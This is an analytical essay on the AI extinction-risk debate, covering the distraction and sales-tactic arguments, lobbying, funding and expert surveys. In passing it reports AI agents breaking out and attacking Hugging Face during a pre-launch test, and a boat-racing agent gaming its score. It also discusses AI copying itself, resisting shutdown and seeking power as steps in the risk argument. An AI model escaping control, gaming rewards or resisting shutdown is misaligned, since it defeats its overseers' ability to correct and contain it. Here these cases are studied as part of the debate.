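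None of this rules out step 4. The AI Futures Project expected the self-improvement loop to start 2 to 10 years after mid-2025, so the loop isn't late yet. The project also expects a steep curve without a sudden jump. On 29 November The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior figure at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. That is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless things changed within weeks or Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely. Only the October report is backed by figures, but his interview remark is more recent.

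AI has spread unevenly. In May 2026 economic growth was ordinary and US unemployment was below 5%, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in October that global call-centre employment had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, a gradual decline for work that chatbots might seem well suited to do. Mathematics changed much faster. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). This still fits the normal-technology view, because mathematicians don't need a regulator's approval or a new factory to use AI. AI research, the field on which step 4 depends, also has few such barriers.

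| Observation | LeCun on language models | Normal technology | AI Futures Project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizons grow tenfold a year | Embarrassing | Compatible | Predicted |
| AI proves major open problems | Embarrassing | Compatible, but embarrassing for Narayanan's remarks on creativity | Predicted in outline |
| DeepMind reports no significant speed-up | Compatible | Predicted | Mildly embarrassing |
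| Models fail to match a new training method | Compatible | Predicted | Mildly embarrassing |
| Growth and employment stay ordinary | Compatible | Predicted | Compatible |
| Half of new mathematics papers disclose AI use | Compatible | Faster than expected | Predicted in outline |
| Agents break out during a test | Compatible, if engineers are to blame | Embarrassing | Predicted in outline |

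## Is talk of extinction a distraction or a sales tactic?

LeCun and Narayanan object to the extinction argument itself, while other anti-doomers object to the publicity it gets. Some say the publicity draws attention away from the harm AI already does, and others say the people who warn of extinction have something to gain.

### The Distraction Argument

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Gebru has called the extinction story a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI. Swoboda and colleagues assemble remarks like these into an argument with two premises:

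1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Politicians write laws for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

If both premises are true, talk of existential risk is a distraction. Swoboda and colleagues therefore ask whether each effect exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether the effect would distract anyone.

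Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. The simpler explanation than extinction talk attracting the money is that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the worry about extinction. Some of the extra money could also go towards fixing present harms. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, as they were in debates about tobacco and energy, though in those they usually played down the risks.

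The evidence for the other two effects is thinner. When Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images in early 2024, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, so he was still paying attention to present problems. OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that year that the company's agreements with staff stopped them from reporting safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted everyone to discuss such risks. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

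Some of this evidence is out of date. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The agreement looks a lot like the second effect. But the Hugging Face attack explains it at least as well as talk of extinction does, and Nvidia signed it even though Huang rejects such talk.

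Premise 2 is also questionable, because people can worry about two things at once. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why anyone should have to choose between short-term and long-term risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to stop a misaligned superintelligence, so a developer with a fixed budget might have to choose between the two.

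### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people (9,300 American and 1,500 British) and registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short lead text. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

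The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The test of the distraction claim is what happened to people's ratings of immediate harms. The main changes, compared with the control group, were:

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat (June) |
| --- | --- | --- |
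| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but five of the six are positive. Most are too small to distinguish from chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, enough for three or four to pass the usual significance test by luck, so they applied a stricter one. Only the +0.18 passed. The −0.42, the study's best evidence for distraction, narrowly failed and disappeared in the larger repeat. People in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

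This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline crowds out a reader's other worries. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, and we can learn little from it about institutions. A survey participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee has limited time to divide between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Anyone who wants to defend the Distraction Argument should probably defend this institutional version.

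Talk of extinction may also be a poor distraction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group.

### Do the warnings sell AI?

Critics make three different claims about what AI companies gain from warning of catastrophe. The simplest is that the warnings are advertising, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. For example, an investor could take a speech that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published in October 2025 as a sales pitch. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was deeply afraid. He also said that Anthropic's latest model was excellent at coding and that he saw no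 technical obstacles ahead.

The warnings haven't put customers off. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $7 billion in October 2025 to $65 billion by August 2026. But in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) attributes the growth partly to demand for the company's coding tools, which programmers would presumably buy without the warnings.

Some of Anthropic's critics think the warnings are bad for business. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts that Amodei was turning the public against AI, which had fed opposition to data centres and made things harder for AI companies. Amodei replied that the public distrusted the industry mainly because it hadn't delivered on its big promises, such as curing cancer. The warnings could conceivably impress corporate customers while alienating voters, but a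 sales tactic with that effect would also do the company significant harm.

The timing also counts against the marketing theory. In December 2016 Clark and Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI then, published a blog post about an AI that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. Instead, it scored more points by circling in the middle of the course, hitting the same target and setting itself on fire, and never finished the race. Clark recalls Amodei saying that the boat "explains the safety problem". Anthropic didn't exist yet and OpenAI had no chatbot to sell, so even if the two exaggerate now, they didn't invent the worry to promote a product.

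### Do they win rules that shut out rivals?

Andreessen made the best-known version of the regulatory capture claim in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported Prohibition because they believed alcohol ruined lives, and bootleggers supported it because they could make money selling illegal drink. Andreessen compared the Baptists to people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers to executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-weight models. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, citing the banking reforms after 2008, which in his view left the biggest banks bigger. He also suspected that some apparent Baptists are paid to attack AI. He acknowledged, though, that bootleggers could use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists were right.

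On 14 October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, responded to Clark's speech by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Krishnan also accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using California to impose its rules on the whole country. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but his firm had invested in it, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

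Clark found the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and had backed SB 53 only because Congress was slow to pass a national standard, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

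A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. He had earlier told KQED that the company didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" doing so.

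Claims of regulatory capture are best judged by what the rule does. SB 53 applied to Anthropic and cost small start-ups nothing, which is close to the opposite of what Sacks described. A more plausible charge is that the law demands little of a company that already publishes its safety protocols and more of a less careful rival of the same size. If that helps Anthropic, it does so against companies like Meta and xAI, which can defend their own interests.

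The charge would be stronger against a licensing agency, because a company with billions in revenue can wait for its models to be tested more easily than one with six months of cash. In August 2026 Sacks warned of a "DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers, where models would queue for testing while China raced ahead. In the post that set off this exchange, Amodei had already argued that the effect of regulation depends on what the rules contain, and said his company tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and favour smaller competitors. He also said he wanted to leave room for open-weight models while addressing their specific risks.

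That last qualification matters because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. If such models became dangerous enough, a rule that protected the public from them would also protect companies that keep their models closed, such as Anthropic. Sacks summed up the underlying disagreement fairly well when he wrote that Amodei thinks advanced AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". People could hold either view without a financial interest in it.

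### Do the companies want relief from the law?

Huang thinks the companies want something else. In September 2026 he told CBS that if people "read between the lines", the AI companies were "not asking for more laws" but "to be relieved of the laws we do have". This more or less contradicts Sacks, who thinks they want a great deal more regulation. (The two could both be right if a company hoped to use a licence as a defence in court.)

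There is some truth in Huang's claim. Several AI companies have agreed to slow down together, and they now face an antitrust lawsuit that calls their plans "self-serving", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that OpenAI lobbied in the third quarter of 2026 for protection from antitrust law when companies share information. But antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from colluding, so companies that wanted to coordinate a slowdown would need some protection from it even if their motives were good. Huang stressed civil and criminal liability to Klein, which is a separate issue, and the published summaries of OpenAI's lobbying list no request for immunity when its systems do damage.

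Huang's reason for suspecting a hidden motive is weak. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports him saying that the warnings made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and then that he didn't know what the motives were. The warnings make no sense only if they are false, and he would need to show that they are. He had been more careful a few weeks earlier. When Trump phoned him on stage and called the fear of AI a hoax, Huang declined to use the word. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, recalls that he also said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control.

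### People with nothing to sell

All three claims are about companies, and many of the people who warn of extinction don't run one. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and members of civil society also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Hinton left Google largely so that he could criticise it freely. Good and Bostrom made the main arguments before companies were selling chatbots.

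This is a good reply to anyone who thinks talk of extinction is purely a marketing campaign. But these people still have something at stake, because researchers need grants and charities need donors. Sacks took up that point in November 2025, when he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it.

The figure comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps the groups that work on AI risk. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) explains that Weiss-Blatt has counted hundreds of these groups and traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism. The main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient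 Giving), is by far the largest donor. Some of the donors also have a financial interest in AI, since Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and Moskovitz took part in it.

Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion is a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, but the two countries differ in many other ways. And as the blogger Matthew Adelstein told Roytburg, people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which aren't what the billionaires talk about. That fits Hoes and Gilardi's results and makes it hard to believe that a propaganda campaign about extinction has succeeded.

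### Who pays for journalism?

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a more delicate case. It pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms including Bloomberg, Time and The Verge. Its largest donor is Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One group in the story, the Future of Life Institute, also helps fund Tarbell. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI complained to NBC about the reporter's funding, but not about the reporting, and that NBC added a disclosure.

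Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and Tani found that its fellows had produced real scoops, including some critical of Anthropic. He still thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. He is right about that, and NBC should have disclosed the link from the beginning. But a donor can influence which stories reporters pursue without making any of them false.

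### Elections, lobbying and investments

Each side also has a network of super PACs, funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The totals below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The lobbying figures combine Infobae's third-quarter figures with the first-half figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

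| Money | Main sources | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public First, for stricter AI rules | Anthropic (half) and other donors | $80 million raised; over $63 million spent |
| Leading the Future, for light federal rules | Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman | $125 million raised; at least $54 million spent |
| Federal lobbying, January to September 2026 | Nvidia | $6.0 million |
| | Anthropic | $5.6 million |
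| | OpenAI | $3.8 million |

Public First spent more on the midterms than its rival, Leading the Future. In a New York primary it spent $15 million on a candidate who lost, against $8 million from Leading the Future. Anthropic spends almost as much on lobbying as Nvidia, though some of that goes towards issues other than stricter rules, such as who pays for data centres' electricity. These figures don't support Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and told reporters in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that the sector lobbies as much to deter regulation as to win government support.

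Neither network is very transparent about its interests. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), Public First has taken millions from donors whose names aren't public, and the venture capital firm behind much of Leading the Future's money has a large stake in OpenAI. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

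These sums are small next to the value of the anti-doomers' businesses. If $1 billion in grants over many years is a reason for suspicion, so are the anti-doomers' financial interests. Nvidia's market value rose from $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 to about $6 trillion in October 2026, and if its customers slowed down, most of their spending on AI would too. Sacks had more than 430 investments in cryptocurrency and AI companies while he was AI czar, according to a New York Times investigation that Gizmodo summarised.

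### What can a motive show?

A person's motives affect how strongly their statements count as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that some danger is real, and then an expert warns of it. If the expert is four times as likely to give the warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, the reader's estimate should rise to about 17%. If the expert's income depends on the warning, and the expert would give it either way, the estimate should stay at 5%. It shouldn't fall, because such a warning isn't evidence of safety. Likewise, a reassurance that an expert would give either way isn't evidence of danger.

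By this rule, Huang's "0% chance" deserves little weight as testimony, since the head of Nvidia would probably say something similar whether or not it was true. Origo's *Nem látja a világvégét a mesterséges intelligencia miatt az Nvidia vezére* (2026), a Hungarian report on his views, applies the rule correctly, noting that Nvidia's profits make his position easier to understand but don't refute his arguments, which still need an answer. He told Klein, for example, that a company can always decide not to launch an unsafe product. The problem with this argument, which has nothing to do with chip sales, is that an AI system can do harm before it is launched. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a pre-launch test.

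Readers should apply the same discount to Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, because he might gain from rules that bind his rivals or from a reputation for candour. They don't need to discount his claim about the revenue threshold in SB 53, since anyone can read the law. In the speech that annoyed Sacks, Clark said that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is just a machine. That is the same kind of argument as Sacks's argument about the billion dollars, and it is no better as a reason to believe that AI is dangerous. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote Swoboda and colleagues' defence of the warnings, works at the Future of Life Institute. Readers can check the paper's reasoning for themselves, and should do so more carefully because of that connection.

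Motives matter most when outsiders can't check a claim. When a company reports how its unreleased models behaved in its own tests, the public has to rely on its honesty. The company might exaggerate the results to impress investors or play them down to avoid regulation. Outside auditors with access to the models would help guard against both.

People can also give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests. Huang told Klein that if AI companies really couldn't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", and those companies are among his best customers. That statement deserves more weight than his estimate of zero, though he risks little by making it while he believes the companies can contain their experiments. Amodei has called for a slowdown, which would cost Anthropic money if it slowed alone, but much less if its competitors had to slow as well.

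Money can't account for the whole disagreement, since Hinton and Mitchell disagree about extinction and neither is selling AI.

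## How far do the two sides answer each other?

People who warn of extinction often complain that anti-doomers dismiss the argument without engaging with it. Some anti-doomers do, but others have argued about it in detail, sometimes with the people who developed it. A sceptic can respond at four levels:

- Dismissal: the speaker calls the claim absurd, or science fiction, and gives no reason to doubt any of the five steps.
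- Attack on motive: the speaker explains why someone would make the claim, and leaves aside whether it is true.
- Denial of a named step: the speaker says which step fails and why.
- Reply: the speaker also answers the best objection to that denial.

People often dismiss the other side with just a label. *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (Dawn, 2026) reports that critics in the White House and Silicon Valley call the Future of Life Institute's work "AI doomerism" that will slow innovation and help China. The levels measure engagement rather than correctness, since a one-word dismissal can still be right, as it is for a perpetual-motion machine.

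The table places nine anti-doomers, or pairs of them, at the highest level each has reached, with one dated statement as evidence. The placings are an interpretation, and some of these people would probably dispute theirs. The steps in the risk argument are very capable AI (1), goals that are hard to specify (2), self-preservation and resource-seeking (3), a fast rise in capability (4) and loss of control (5).

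| Who | Steps denied | Level | Statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yann LeCun | 3 and 5 | Reply | Facebook thread with Russell and Bengio, 2019 |
| Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope | 2 and 5 | Reply | Belrose's comments on Byrnes's critique, 2023 |
| Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | 4 and 5 | Reply, but a selective one | Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025 |
| Melanie Mitchell | 2 | Denial of a step | Interview with El País, April 2024 |
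| Marc Andreessen | 3 | Denial of a step | "Why AI Will Save the World", 2023 |
| Andrew Ng | 5 | Denial of a step | Talk in New Delhi, October 2026 |
| Jensen Huang | 5 | Denial of a step | Interview with Ezra Klein, September 2026 |
| David Sacks | None | Attack on motive | Post about Anthropic, October 2025 |
| Timnit Gebru | None | Attack on motive | Remarks at a conference, June 2023 |

Only researchers reach the top level. LeCun is there because of a 2019 thread, and someone who had read only his 2026 interviews could reasonably think he had never encountered the argument. Mitchell told El País that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as that killing everyone is wrong. The usual objection is that a system can know what people value and still pursue something else, as a con artist does. She doesn't answer this objection in the passage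 Swoboda and colleagues quote.

Counting Huang among those who answer the risk argument is generous. His remark to Klein about not launching unsafe products is a reason to doubt step 5, but he has also attacked his opponents' motives. Gebru questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. She objects to where attention and money go, so she arguably doesn't need to refute the five steps.

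### Few sceptics write papers

Academics have written a great deal about why AI might destroy humanity, and very little defending the opposite view. Swoboda and colleagues found the sceptics' case mostly in interviews, opinion pieces, blog posts and social media. They name one exception, a 2022 paper in which the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses. The few other exceptions include Thorstad's paper on power-seeking theorems and the long essays by Narayanan and Kapoor.

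Swoboda and colleagues had to assemble the sceptics' arguments from press reports before they could assess them. They don't attribute the finished versions to anyone, and say they are less concerned with who holds which premise. This is fair to the individuals, but when Swoboda and colleagues reject a premise of the Distraction Argument, no particular sceptic has to answer, because none of them wrote that premise down. A sceptic could also say, with some justification, that opponents wrote the version they refuted.

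### Arguing in public

At the Munk Debate of June 2023, where Tegmark and Bengio faced LeCun and Mitchell, the audience voted before and after on the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. The first vote was 67% for and 33% against, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Only 3% changed their opinion by the end, according to Munk Debates (2023), and the movement was towards LeCun and Mitchell. That puts the final vote at about 64% to 36%, so they gained a little ground but most of the audience still disagreed with them. (If 3% is the net change, more people may have switched, some in each direction.)

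It was hard to tell what anyone had been persuaded of because the motion gave no probability or date. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could have voted either way. One viewer, commenting on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, recalled Mitchell arguing that the fear was "ungrounded speculation" because people had exaggerated such fears in the past. Past false alarms are a reason for initial doubt, but they don't show which step in the current argument is wrong.

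Ng and Hinton had a friendlier exchange that month. In a video that Ng posted, they agreed that language models understand the world to some degree, and that AI scientists should look for a rough consensus on risk, as climate scientists had done on global warming. By October they had gone from discussing a technical question to arguing about motives. Ng told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to bring in rules that would hurt open-source competitors. Hinton answered that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat.

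### Eleven points of agreement

The most productive exchange between the two sides has been Narayanan and Kapoor's with the group behind *AI 2027*. According to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of that forecast, has debated each of them, and his colleague Eli Lifland has debated Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor say they took part in eight to ten moderated conversations within a year. They like the format because participants can edit the recording before anyone else hears it, which makes it easier to ask stupid questions.

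They were less willing to argue in writing. They declined to answer Alexander's long critique of their essay point by point, because they and he disagreed about which disagreements were decisive. Recursive self-improvement, for example, is central for him, and they had barely mentioned it. They argue that each side has its own worldview, vocabulary and standards of evidence, so a sentence taken from one looks foolish in the other. This explanation has some merit, but anyone could use it to avoid answering any criticism. They did go on to answer several of his points.

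In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, another *AI 2027* author, attended a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which he, Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published in Asterisk on 12 November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

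It has eleven points, and the first two are the most useful. They depend on the term "strong AGI", which the six define as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but that strong AGI won't be one if it arrives within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed.

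The six agree that nobody has solved the problem of getting AI to behave as intended, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not have autonomous control of anything critical. They also agree that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, possibly catastrophic, and they want outside audits and better protection for whistleblowers. They disagree about whether people could control much stronger systems without aligning them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

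One prediction that both sides shared has held up poorly. All six thought that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Ten months after they made that prediction, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Perhaps the six didn't count mathematics as science, and people did choose the problem, but the prediction was supposed to hold for more than three years.

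The joint statement covers the next few years, where the two sides differ least. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two long-term aims: a world in which people keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build it. Someone could support both aims without deciding how likely extinction is.

### Have the sceptics done the reading?

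One explanation for the disagreement is that sceptics don't know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Two thirds were academics and about a tenth AI safety researchers. Only 21% said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

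Respondents to Field's survey fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. The first group tended to know fewer safety terms. Of the respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who didn't know it.

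Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement, but the evidence is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship, whose members would both know the terms and worry about the risks.

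People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents didn't know the usual term for the thesis that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, but 51% agreed with it. When Field gave the respondents short passages by Russell and others, their opinions barely changed. If ignorance were the main cause, the reading should have changed them more, though a few minutes' reading may be too little to test this.

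The sample is small, and only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, but the results are still useful for seeing where this group rejects the argument. Some 42% thought human-level AI too distant to be worth worrying about (step 1), 37% expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own (step 3), and 35% thought people could always switch them off (step 5). So no single reply would satisfy them all. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements, which are compatible.

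The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so each side can accuse the other of not knowing the relevant material.

### Eight weeks of argument

A better test is to make people engage and then see whether they still disagree. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to predict events, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, report what happened over the eight weeks:

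| | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| When AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between them. The arguments may not explain even the small changes in their estimates. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

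The bottom half of the table shows where the two groups differed. Nearly everyone expected AI to beat people in over 95% of economically relevant fields, so few sceptics rejected step 1. They expected the consequences to take about four centuries longer. They also doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that led to extinction, and thought that killing every human would remain difficult. The two groups nearly agreed on the risk over a thousand years when harm was defined more widely to include a collapse in human well-being.

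Rosenberg and colleagues also asked each side to find "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, knowing the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

That is very little for one of the best questions they found, and an example from Rosenberg and colleagues helps to explain why. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance that some alarming event will happen by 2030. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.4%. (Weighted by their probabilities, these average 1%.) The event more than triples the sceptic's estimate but still leaves it far from 25%. The Hugging Face attack may be an event of this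 sort, so a sceptic could have taken it seriously, updated sensibly and remained a sceptic.

The two groups had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants began with how humans killed off many large mammals after arriving on most continents. Evidence before 2030 seems unlikely to settle which starting point is better.

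The study was small, and its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped choose the concerned group. The sceptics were also milder than most anti-doomers in this debate. Some thought 1% was a high risk, and one saw no reason for policy to change if the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 25% rather than 1%. That is much closer to Bengio's position on policy than to Huang's.

Their record so far gives no reason to prefer either type of forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022, and 38 of its short-term questions had been resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and both underestimated AI progress, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

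People new to the subject are easier to persuade. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares gave a 13-minute talk on existential risk from AI and Kestin then challenged him with counter-arguments. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and 6 lowered it, and the median rose from about 50% to about 70%. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

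Two people are too few to show that expertise makes anyone sceptical, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the study. But the pattern fits the results of the eight-week experiment. People who already know the arguments have either taken them into account or stopped listening, and it is hard to tell which from a survey.

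### What do experts think now?

The figure both sides quote most comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to headlines saying that researchers think there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. The median of scattered guesses is not a shared opinion, and the mean of 16.2% indicates that a minority gave much higher numbers.

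In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues think such surveys hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. They asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with the 5% median, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

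Two other surveys again collected probabilities, using more specific questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the answers 272 experts gave over three rounds in late 2025. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the views that the institute's regular expert panel gave in May and June 2026.

| Survey | Question | Answer |
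| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Each of 24 risks becomes catastrophic by 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of them |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Greatest single worry | Existential risk: 3% of researchers |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050 | Median 62% |
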